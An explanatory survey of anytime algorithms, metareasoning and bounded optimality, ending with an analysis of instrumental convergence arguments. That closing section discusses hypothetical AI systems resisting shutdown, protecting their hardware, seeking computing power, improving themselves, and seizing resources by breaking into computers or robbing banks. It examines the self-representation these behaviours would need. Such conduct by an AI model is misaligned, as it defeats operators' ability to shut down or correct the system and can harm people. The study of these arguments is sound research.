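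Benchmarks now use similar measures. According to *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), the standard tool for optimisation algorithms that involve chance is the empirical attainment function, which estimates the probability that an algorithm reaches at least a given quality within a given budget. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) plots the quality of a language model's answers against the number of tokens it may use, and summarises the curve by the area under it. The area leaves out information that a planner needs. A planner with a short deadline should prefer an algorithm that improves quickly and then stalls to one that starts slowly and keeps improving, but the two can have the same area, as the paper on Bayesian racing notes of a similar measure.

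### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

ARA* is an interruptible algorithm, whereas a contract algorithm needs a running time fixed in advance. The contract algorithm uses this limit to set internal parameters, such as search depth, and may have no answer if stopped early. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, but interruptible ones suit more situations because a planner's deadline may be unknown.

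Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The planner runs the contract algorithm with a limit of 1 second, then restarts it with limits of 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. When interrupted, the planner returns the answer from the longest run it has finished.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the planner has used the time but has no result from it. If the interruption comes just before the end of the 16-second run, the planner has worked for almost 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds, but its answer comes from the 8-second run. About 16 seconds went on the unfinished run and 7 on shorter runs whose answers had already been replaced. In general, if the last finished run took 2ᵏ seconds, the next one ends 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 seconds after the planner started, which is just under four times as long. So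 once the first run has finished, the planner always has an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the total time so far.

This factor of four is the schedule's acceleration ratio, the increase in computer speed that would make up for not knowing the deadline. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the ratio is r²/(r − 1), which is lowest at r = 2, where it equals 4. It rises to 4.5 at both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) that no schedule of any kind has a lower ratio than 4 on a single processor. With m processors, Bernstein and his co-authors found the best possible ratio to be (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and approaches 1 as m grows.

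The factor applies to time, and the loss of quality depends on the profile. For example, if a contract algorithm's quality after t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/10), the last run finished just before 15 seconds is the 4-second one, with a quality of 0.33, whereas a single 15-second run would have reached 0.78. Restarting loses much less quality once returns have diminished. Just before 63 seconds, the last finished run has a quality of 0.80, and a single 63-second run would have reached nearly 1.

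*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) investigates how some information about the deadline can reduce the loss. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes a family of doubling schedules that differ only in scale and all have a ratio of 4. A planner that expects an interruption at a certain time can choose the scale so that a run finishes exactly then, which gives that run half of the elapsed time instead of a quarter. But if the interruption comes just before that run finishes, the planner has to use the previous run, which had only about a quarter.

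### Dividing time among components

Many systems contain several anytime algorithms, and the metalevel has to divide time among them. Zilberstein (1996) surveyed the resulting control problems in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*.

The components may form a chain. Suppose a robot builds a map from its sensor readings for x seconds and then plans a route on the map for y seconds. If errors in either step spoil the result, the quality of the route might be the product of two profiles:

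(1 − exp(−x/10)) × (1 − exp(−y/5))

With 20 seconds to divide, the best split is about 11.6 seconds for the map and 8.4 for the route, which gives a quality of 0.56. Giving 5 seconds to the map and 15 to the route yields only 0.37, because the robot would be planning carefully on a bad map. At the best split, adding a little time to either step would raise that step's quality by the same percentage.

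With 40 seconds, the robot should spend about 24.5 on the map. It therefore needs the total time before it starts, so the combined system is a contract algorithm even if both components are interruptible. The doubling schedule can make it interruptible. Recording the best achievable quality for each total time gives a profile for the combined system (0.56 at 20 seconds, 0.87 at 40), which designers can use when they build the system into a larger one.

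The rule is different when the components work on separate problems. Schut and Wooldridge describe a method by Boddy and Dean that schedules an agent's procedures for responding to different events to maximize overall satisfaction. If the values of the answers add up and returns diminish, each second should go to the procedure whose answer will increase most in value.

Components can also be alternatives, only one of which has to succeed. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of catching a bus that leaves in 30 minutes. There are several routes to the station, and the planner doesn't know how long each will take to plan in detail or to travel. Planning and travel both use up the same 30 minutes, and dividing the planning time evenly might leave every route half planned. The researchers proved that this allocation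 problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their approximate method did nearly as well as a tree search with negligible computation.

### Deciding when to stop

A metalevel can choose the running time before the algorithm starts, which Hansen and Zilberstein call fixed allocation. To do so, it needs a performance profile and a time-dependent utility function U(q, t), which gives the utility of an answer of quality q at time t. In the simplest case, U is the value of the answer minus a penalty for the time used.

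Suppose again that quality follows 1 − exp(−t/10), and that each second costs 0.02. The net value is

1 − exp(−t/10) − 0.02t

The net value rises as long as quality grows faster than 0.02 per second. It peaks when exp(−t/10)/10 = 0.02, which gives t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 seconds. At that point the quality is 0.8, the time penalty is 0.322, and the net value is 0.478. Stopping at 10 seconds would give a net value of 0.432, and stopping at 30 seconds would give 0.350, despite the better answer. If the time penalty were 0.1 per second or more, the algorithm would not be worth starting.

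Fixed allocation works well when runs are predictable. When they vary, a monitor can check the quality during the run and revise the decision. For the profile in the example, the expected improvement at quality q is (1 − q)/10 per second. If this holds regardless of how the run reached q, continuing is worth the time until q reaches 0.8. The monitor therefore stops at that quality instead of at a fixed time. If a run reaches 0.8 after 9 seconds, stopping gives a net value of 0.62, compared with an expected 0.58 for continuing to 16.1 seconds. If a run has reached only 0.6 after 16.1 seconds, the monitor lets it continue.

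This monitor compares stopping now with running for one more step, as the myopic policy does for single computations. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this rule is optimal if checking takes negligible time and if, once one more step is not worthwhile, no later step would be either. Some algorithms don't meet the second condition. For example, the quality of an answer might stay at 0.5 for five seconds and then jump to 0.8. If the delay reduces the answer's value by 0.1, waiting for the jump gives a net gain of 0.2. But a myopic monitor would stop too early, because no single step before the jump looks worthwhile.

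To look further ahead, they calculate a value for every combination of quality and time, comparing stopping with continuing in the same way as for single computations:

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }

The calculation starts at the longest permitted running time and works backwards. Designers can do it in advance and store the result as a table, so the monitor only has to look up whether to continue. With 100 levels of quality and 100 time steps, the calculation takes on the order of a million operations. Hansen and Zilberstein extend the method to choose how often to check, since checking also takes time. They also extend it to track changes in the outside world that make an answer more urgent.

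### When the profile is wrong

Any of these rules can fail if the profile is inaccurate, but some errors do far more harm than others. The table shows the results when a planner stops at 16.1 seconds based on the profile 1 − exp(−t/10), but the actual quality follows a different curve. Each second still reduces utility by 0.02.

| Actual quality after t seconds | Best stopping time | Net value at that time | Net value at 16.1 seconds |
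|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−t/5) | 11.5 s | 0.670 | 0.638 |
| 1 − exp(−t/10) | 16.1 s | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| 1 − exp(−t/20) | 18.3 s | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| 1 − exp(−t/100) | 0 s | 0 | −0.173 |
| 0 until 20 s, then 0.9 | 20 s | 0.500 | −0.322 |

Misjudging the algorithm's speed by a factor of two hardly matters, because net value changes slowly near its peak. If the algorithm is ten times slower than expected, the planner should not have started it. Misjudging the shape of the curve is worst, because the planner then stops the algorithm four seconds before the answer arrives.

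Monitoring helps in the last case. A monitor that stops the algorithm when quality reaches 0.8 would let it run past 16.1 seconds and stop it at 20, for a net value of 0.5. But the same monitor can do worse than fixed allocation on a problem where the algorithm never gets beyond 0.7. It would keep predicting an improvement of 0.03 per second, which exceeds the penalty for time, and would let the algorithm run until it reached the maximum running time its designers had set.

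Svegliato and his co-authors list several reasons why measured profiles are unreliable. A profile averages over many problems and may not fit the one at hand. The sample problems may differ from those the system is later used on. The profile also divides time and quality into coarse steps, and the designers measured it under particular processor and memory conditions. A stopping rule that is provably optimal for a given profile can therefore perform poorly in practice.

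In their alternative, the monitor predicts the rest of the run by fitting a curve to the quality so far, so it needs no measured profile. On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, a monitor that considered the whole predicted curve lost 1.1% to 1.6% of utility on average, compared with 1.8% to 3.7% for Hansen and Zilberstein's method with a measured profile. Monitors that looked only one step ahead lost 14% to 37% with the fitted curve and 34% to 57% with the measured profile. How far ahead the monitor looked therefore mattered more than whether it used a fitted curve or a measured profile. The fitted curve still assumes diminishing returns, because the researchers chose a family of curves with that shape. A long plateau followed by a late jump could also make its predictions wrong.

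Sometimes the forecast is accurate but the measure of quality is wrong. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) examines planners that repeatedly refine an action to lower its predicted cost. Refinement can keep lowering the predicted cost while making the planner less likely to succeed at the task. The paper constructs pairs of problems in which the predicted cost falls identically but the best stopping points differ. A rule based only on predicted cost must stop at the same point in both, so it sacrifices some chance of success in at least one. The proof covers an idealised case in which the planner uses the same amount of refinement throughout a task. A planner can't avoid this error by monitoring predicted cost more closely, and may need to check its predictions against the results of its actions.

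### What a profile represents and what it omits

A performance profile, dynamic or not, describes only how answer quality varies with running time for a class of problems. The stopping rules above need only this and a measure of how much delay reduces an answer's value.

The profile depends on the machine but contains no description of it. If the operator moves the program to a slower processor, the figures in the table become wrong, and the table has no information that would trace the error to the processor. The designers have to measure the profile again.

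The calculations also don't include the people who own or operate the machine. They represent an interruption only as a time, or as a probability for each possible time. The doubling schedule is the same whether the interruption comes from a bus leaving or an engineer shutting the program down, and it gives the planner no way to influence when the interruption comes.

A profile also contains nothing about the program's future after the run. It ends at the algorithm's maximum running time, and the utility function depends only on the answer and the time it took. A planner can therefore calculate that it should stop after 16.1 seconds without representing what will happen to it afterward, including whether it will ever run again.

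## Bounded optimality: choosing the program instead of the computation

A monitor that looks up its stopping rule in a table is quick because its designers measured the profile and solved the equations beforehand. Without that help, a planner has to use computation to decide what to compute.

### The regress

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. A bettor who followed the theory would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

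Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, starts from this question. In one of his examples, a person chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person could test the number on a computer, look for an approximation or buy a book of algorithms. Picking the best of these methods, as an economist might assume the person does, may be as hard as the original choice. Any method for choosing among them must itself be chosen, and so on without end.

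The higher levels can be hard even when the planner knows a great deal. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour of computation would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city, so adding an hour to that five-hour plan doesn't produce the best six-hour plan. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best way to divide the time is NP-complete, and so intractable in general. It becomes tractable if returns diminish from the start, but many algorithms have a set-up phase in which the answer doesn't improve.

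Writing down the metalevel problem may itself take too long. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives a general construction, which runs the planner until it halts and records every internal state it passes through, but by then the planner has solved the original problem. Shorter constructions may exist, but nobody can be sure of finding one without further assumptions about the planner.

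### Fixing the top level

One way to stop the regress is to make the highest level so simple that its cost hardly matters. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a program that can prepare a problem, for example by reformulating it, before executing a solution. Its total time is

t = t_m + t_e + t_mm

where t_m is the time for preparation, t_e the time for execution, and t_mm the time it takes to decide how to divide the first two.

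Suppose that after t_e seconds of execution the quality of the answer is 1 − exp(−K t_e). The rate K is 0.1 without preparation, and each second of preparation adds 0.05 to it. Reaching a quality of 0.9 without preparation takes 23 seconds. With preparation it takes

t_m + 2.3/(0.1 + 0.05 t_m)

seconds, which is lowest when the program prepares for 4.8 seconds and executes for 6.8, a total of 11.6. If each second of preparation added less than about 0.004 to K, the program should skip preparation altogether.

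The program can find the best division by putting a few numbers into a formula, so t_mm is small and doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, the program takes 0.01 seconds to work out that it should execute for 9.16 seconds. But the result is reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold. Someone has to derive the formula and measure how much preparation speeds up execution, and the program can't check either.

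Zilberstein takes the object-level method as given and looks for the best way to control it. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) quotes his view that an agent is boundedly rational when its metareasoning component is optimal in this way. Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring table is an example of such control. An agent can meet this standard even if a different object-level method, perhaps with no monitor at all, would do better on the same machine.

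Other writers give up optimality at the top level. *Defeasible Decisions*, published online in 2013, calls the regress "Hamlet's problem" and proposes that a reasoner should act once it finds an argument for acting now, even if more reasoning might have overturned that argument. The philosopher Jon Elster likewise recommended stopping at some level and satisficing. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) replies that a satisficer still has to choose a standard, an order of search and a rule for adjusting the standard, and could deliberate further about each. Thorstad adds that it may well be right to stop deliberating at some point, but that a solution to the regress has to show why.

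*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner with no separate metalevel. It draws options at random, favouring those that its prior knowledge suggests are good, and is more likely to accept options with higher utility. A single parameter, which the designer still has to set, controls how demanding the planner is. The number of options it inspects depends on this parameter and on how common good options are, but not on the total number of options.

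Lipman's solution is to let the regress continue. He proved that if one keeps adding ways to choose among ways of choosing, even beyond every finite level, the list of options eventually stops growing. The person in the model then takes whichever option on the complete list seems best. Economists go through this sequence to describe the person's situation correctly, and Lipman doesn't suppose that the person thinks it through. Thorstad objects that a problem with infinitely many levels has little to do with the problems that people with limited powers face.

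### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian also leave the hard work to someone outside the agent, in their case its designer. They distinguish four notions of rationality by what each requires to be optimal.

A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment. An agent function f specifies what an agent does after every possible history of perceptions, and V(f, E) is its expected utility in a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest V. In tournament chess, it would make the best move without using any time. No program on a real computer can do this, because the definition leaves out the time needed to choose.

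An agent with calculative rationality eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began deliberating. Shannon's exhaustive chess search has this property. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, in which case it would lose the game on time before choosing a move.

Russell and Subramanian read Good's Type II rationality as metalevel rationality, which requires the best combination of computations and action for each decision. With a time limit for each move, a chess program that met this standard would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could find within the limit. The definition includes the time spent examining those positions but not the time spent choosing them.

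Bounded optimality requires the best program. If L_M is the set of programs that can run on a machine M, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

where V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in the environments E. If the program does any metareasoning, it does it on M, and its actions come later as a result. V therefore already includes the cost of metareasoning at every level, and there is no further level to account for. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) does its accounts in the same way, counting the selection of computations as part of an agent's work along with reading observations and updating beliefs.

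Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian calculate that 8 megabytes can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions. That program might have an elaborate metalevel or none. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students and concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

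### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that sorts mail. The machine scans the address on each letter and sends it to a bin. It has several procedures for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program for this machine is a fixed list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine acts on the answer from the most accurate procedure it has finished. If it hasn't finished any, it rejects the letter.

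Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of addresses correctly, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and reads 90% correctly. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and a rejected or wrongly sorted one is worth 0. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. The table gives the expected value per letter when the next letter arrives after exactly 7 seconds, when there is no deadline but each second subtracts 0.05, and when the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

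| Program | Deadline at 7 s | 0.05 per second | Random deadline within 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Slow only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that a single procedure is always enough when the deadline is known or each second carries a fixed penalty. With a known deadline, the designer should pick the most accurate procedure that finishes in time, and with a fixed penalty, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty. With a random deadline, a sequence of procedures can be better, because the machine can use the quick answer if the next letter arrives early. This assumes the machine gets a signal when the next letter arrives and can act on it immediately.

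At least one of the best sequences runs the procedures in order of increasing accuracy, so the designer has far fewer sequences to compare. For n procedures with a total running time of L, a designer can find the best sequence in a number of steps proportional to n²L. With 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million.

In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the sequence gained about 7% more utility than the single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. Networks chosen by simple rules of thumb did worse. One chosen to finish in time for 90% of letters performed poorly when letters came quickly, and one chosen to finish in time for 50% performed very poorly when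 they came slowly.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Few planning problems are as simple as this one, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program would match any rival if it had a faster machine. Computer scientists allow themselves similar slack when they call an algorithm efficient without regard to constant factors.

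This slack makes it possible to build one program that suits many kinds of time pressure. The program follows the doubling schedule for contract algorithms, running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. In Russell and Subramanian's example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, running the first two in order is bounded-optimal and yields the 0.5 answer after 7 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the doubling program has the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, and its answer is always at least as good as the bounded-optimal program's. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the answer's value, the designer must also give the doubling program a target quality, because its own results don't show when to stop.

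The constant k can matter a lot in practice. If the two-procedure mail sorter ran at a quarter of its speed, its value with a random deadline would fall from 0.54 to 0.12. Asymptotic bounded optimality is therefore better for judging whether a design is broadly sound than for predicting how well it will perform on a particular machine.

### Who finds the program

One objection is that designers still have to find the best program, and their time is limited too, so the regress seems to start again with them.

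Part of the reply is that designers do the work once and the program uses the result many times. A sorter handles more than three million letters a year at six a minute, so a calculation of 1.3 million steps averages less than one step per letter over a year. The designers can also use a larger computer and take as long as they like before the first letter arrives. This doesn't guarantee that they will find the best program among 2^(2²⁶) candidates. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, where the problem can be solved. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to reach for larger classes of programs.

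A learning algorithm can do some of the designer's work. Russell and Subramanian consider one that learns a procedure for each running time from sample letters and estimates each procedure's accuracy. If every learned procedure is within ε of the best possible for its running time, and every estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may both overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one.

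Such a search can need a metalevel of its own. Hüllermeier and colleagues discuss automated machine learning tools, which look for a good learning method for a given dataset. One tool, auto-sklearn, starts with methods that did well on earlier data. Another, ML-Plan, reasons about when to stop exploring and start re-examining its best candidates. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools manage their search in a provably optimal way. The regress therefore returns at design time, but it does less harm there because no task is waiting while the search runs.

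A more serious difficulty arises when the designers don't know what problems the program will face. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts how the economist Reinhard Selten stated the regress for this case. A decision-maker facing an unfamiliar problem has no ready-made method, so it must spend part of its limited time working out how to use the rest. Bounded optimality avoids this regress only by averaging over a known set of environments. If letters start to arrive in a different pattern, the sorter's program may no longer be the best, and the definition gives it no way to find a better one.

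Thorstad argues that a rational procedure can produce an irrational answer, and that the two should be judged separately. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people quickly answer 10. On Thorstad's view, their policy of usually trusting quick answers may be rational even though this answer is not. Similarly, when the sorter's quick procedure sends a letter to the wrong bin, that is a mistake, even if no other program would make fewer mistakes. Because bounded optimality is a standard for programs, a program can meet it while making many bad decisions.

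### What the running program has to represent

The sorter's finished program is a list of two procedures, with an instruction to act on the latest answer when the signal comes. It doesn't contain the running times, the probabilities for the next letter's arrival or the penalty for delay, all of which the designer needed to choose the list. The machine can run the list without them, and without the utility function, which Russell and Subramanian define as external to the agent.

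A second sorter could store all this information and work out the best sequence again for each letter. It would arrive at the same list every time and have less time left to read the address. As long as conditions stay the same, the first sorter, which represents nothing about its own computation, does better.

Many systems fall between these two. Russell and Wefald worked out some of the metareasoning in advance so their program could estimate the effect of a computation quickly while it ran. Hansen and Zilberstein's monitor keeps only its table. The more of this reasoning designers do beforehand, the less the running program has to represent about its own computation.

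Efficient use of computation is therefore not evidence of a self-model, even one that covers only running times. An observer who saw the first sorter divide its time perfectly could not tell whether the machine or its designer had worked out the division. The observer could learn more from a change in conditions. If letters began to arrive exactly every 7 seconds, the fixed program would still run the quick procedure first and would sort 60% of them correctly. A sorter that represented its running times could switch to the slow procedure and sort 90% correctly. But the switch would be evidence of such a representation only if the designer had not already included a rule for regular arrivals.

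Under bounded optimality, the best program in some settings may well have a model of itself. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that continually decide how much computation, money and human attention to devote to a decision. If their tasks vary too much for designers to plan for, the agents may need to forecast their own running time. Russell and Subramanian expected that a learning agent with too small a program would have to rewrite itself as it became obsolete. To do that well, it would probably need to represent parts of its own program, which the mail sorter never has to do.

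## What instrumental convergence arguments assume about a system's model of itself

Russell and Subramanian expected a learning agent that outgrows its program to modify itself. Self-modification also comes first in a well-known argument for instrumental convergence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that goal-seeking systems would have "drives" to model their own operation and improve themselves, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

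In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as a thesis about reasons. Some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different goals file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to file them.

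### Three means, premise by premise

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The case for acquiring resources rests on four premises, some of them unstated:

1. The robot takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most wins.
2. More computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, would lead to more wins.
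3. Some of the actions open to the robot would obtain these things.
4. Those actions would bring more wins than they cost.

The robot will therefore take such actions, which may include breaking into computers and robbing banks, because its goal gives weight only to chess. Bostrom adds that the second and fourth premises depend on technology. An agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it needed, and could easily collect more of both. An agent without it, or one with equally powerful competitors, may find that acquiring more is not worth the resources required.

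The argument for better reasoning has the same form. An agent that reasons better makes better choices and so is more likely to achieve its goals. Omohundro notes that a more efficient algorithm takes resources to develop only once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs, which is a reason to make the improvement early. Bostrom accepts the argument with exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and knowledge may take more effort to acquire and store than it is worth.

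Bostrom's argument for continued operation starts from a goal that extends into the future. An agent that is still running then can often make success more likely, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the argument as a single conditional about playing good chess. One of its clauses is that a system that is off plays no chess. A system can act on this obvious fact only if it represents it.

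### A formal model of resource acquisition

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument about resources mathematically. In its model, the world consists of separate regions. At every time step, the agent picks an action for each region, which may change that region's state. The actions it can pick depend on the resources it allots to the region. A resource is anything that makes further actions available, so the term covers technology as well as energy and matter. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones.

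The agent chooses among strategies that each fix every action and allocation from start to finish. It assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and picks a strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could end in. Whether the agent will leave such a region alone matters because people might live there.

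The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate the energy used to make them. The first theorem covers a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the region offers a cheap lunch, and some optimal strategy leaves enough spare resources to start it, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources there, which shows only that the agent might do so. By the second theorem, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if they would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them.

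The third theorem extends this to a region the agent cares about somewhat. Suppose resources from the region would raise total utility elsewhere from 10 to 14, and the region's own state can change utility by at most 3. Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. If the region's state could change utility by 5, the theorem would not determine whether they do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 000 and is indifferent to another region of three bits. Using only the first region, it could burn one bit to flip another and end with a single 1. If it instead burns all three bits in the second region, it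 can turn the first into 111.

Even if the agent cared about the second region, it would still set bits there to 1 or burn them until at most one 0 was left, whatever arrangement the inhabitants preferred. It also has a reason to use resources from the inhabited region as well as those elsewhere, unless extracting them from the inhabited region uses up more than it yields. The model therefore counts against the view that powerful systems would ignore people because resources are plentiful elsewhere.

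However, the agent in this model is not part of its world. No region contains its hardware, so no event can damage it or make it faster. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that one could represent the agent's death as a state of some region after which the agent's actions have no effect, and computing power as a resource that lets it act more often than once every hundred steps. They consider both devices ad hoc.

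The agent also finds an optimal strategy without any computation, which makes it perfectly rational in Russell and Subramanian's sense. A faster processor wouldn't improve its planning, because its plan is already optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal incentives to acquire computing power, but they don't provide such a model.

### What the system has to represent

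Since these theorems concern an agent with no self-model, a system may need only a model of the world to acquire outside resources. It seems to need more to protect or improve itself, because it has to represent itself as something that people or events can stop or change. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a self-model. The table separates three things a system might represent, using a program that plans delivery routes as the example.

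| What the system represents | Example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| How its algorithm's results vary with time | Ten more seconds of search shorten a route by 1% on average | When to stop searching |
| What it is good and bad at | It often misjudges routes with more than 200 stops | When to pass a problem to another program or a person |
| Itself as a running machine | It runs on a server that the operator shuts down at 6 p.m. | Whether to act on events that would stop it or change its compute budget |

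A performance profile belongs in the first row. A system can have any one of these representations without the others. For example, the route planner could predict its own errors accurately without any information about servers or operators.

For many resources, a world model is enough. A program that runs a paperclip factory can order steel if it represents how steel becomes paperclips. But to seek computing power for its own reasoning, a system also has to represent how more computation would improve its results, and that some outside action, such as renting a server, would give it more computation. Omohundro's chess robot is a poor example of a system that needs only a world model, because even the money it acquires would pay for books and tutors to improve its own play.

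Self-protection doesn't require a planner to represent the machine it controls as itself. Suppose a planner on a distant server directs a robot that moves crates around a warehouse. According to its world model, the robot will deliver no more crates if someone unplugs it. If the planner can lock the door to the charging room, this prediction may give it a reason to do so, the same reason it would have to protect a conveyor belt.

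The planner would protect its own server in this way only if it also predicted that the crates would stop moving when the server stopped. Many planners could not predict this, because their models cover the problem but not the machine working on it. To predict it, a planner would only have to represent that its later actions depend on a particular machine, which is a minimal version of what the third row of the table describes. It would not need a richer concept of itself.

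What a system represents as itself also affects what it would protect. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so the survival of one machine may matter little to an advanced program. Omohundro agrees that copies make the loss of any one less serious, but he expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of the other copies' commitment.

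The claim about self-improvement needs a similar qualification. Omohundro writes that a complete redesign "requires" a precise model of the system's current design, and especially of its utility function. But in a 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he concludes that a system would first set out to acquire this model, because a careless change to its software could alter its goals and lead it to act against its present ones from then on. His argument assumes only that the system starts with some ability to predict the effects of its actions, including actions that change its own software or hardware.

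Cruder improvement requires even less. A planner could try ten settings of its search algorithm on sample problems and keep the one with the best results. It would need a score for each setting and a way to change the setting, but it would not need to know why one worked better than another.

A more complete self-model could even discourage self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that a more capable successor threatens the system that builds it in the same way that advanced AI threatens people. Suppose a system's goal gives it credit only for the paperclips it produces itself. If it builds a more capable system and copies this goal into it, the new system gets credit only for its own paperclips. The original then has to compete for steel with a more capable system.

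Salib considers ways around this, such as having both systems work towards one shared score, but argues that self-alignment is mostly no easier than the alignment problem people face. On this view, whether a system would improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and giving an improved version the right goals. If Salib is right, a system that can change its own code could be more likely to do so when it represents the consequences poorly.

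### The other conditions

A system that represents a useful means will pursue it only if it also chooses its actions by their expected outcomes. Omohundro argues that advanced systems would come to choose this way because other ways of choosing waste resources. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Bostrom replies to arguments of this type that some inconsistencies do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them, and that removing them takes effort.

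Alex Turner argues more broadly in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that the world determines which plans would succeed, but how a system generates and selects plans determines which ones it carries out. A system that rejects unsafe plans before comparing the rest will behave differently from one that maximizes its chance of success, though it may succeed less often. The mail sorter with a fixed list of procedures doesn't compare expected outcomes at all.

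The system must also have actions available that affect its resources or its survival. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a research project's blog post, makes this objection to Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot. A chess program searches a space that its designers have limited to chess. More computing power would let it search further, but would not lead it to consider stopping its operator from unplugging it. The post concedes that the argument doesn't cover systems with a wider range of actions. If someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, the drone might well kill its opponent. Omohundro's robot can also act in the physical world, so he and the post are largely describing different machines.

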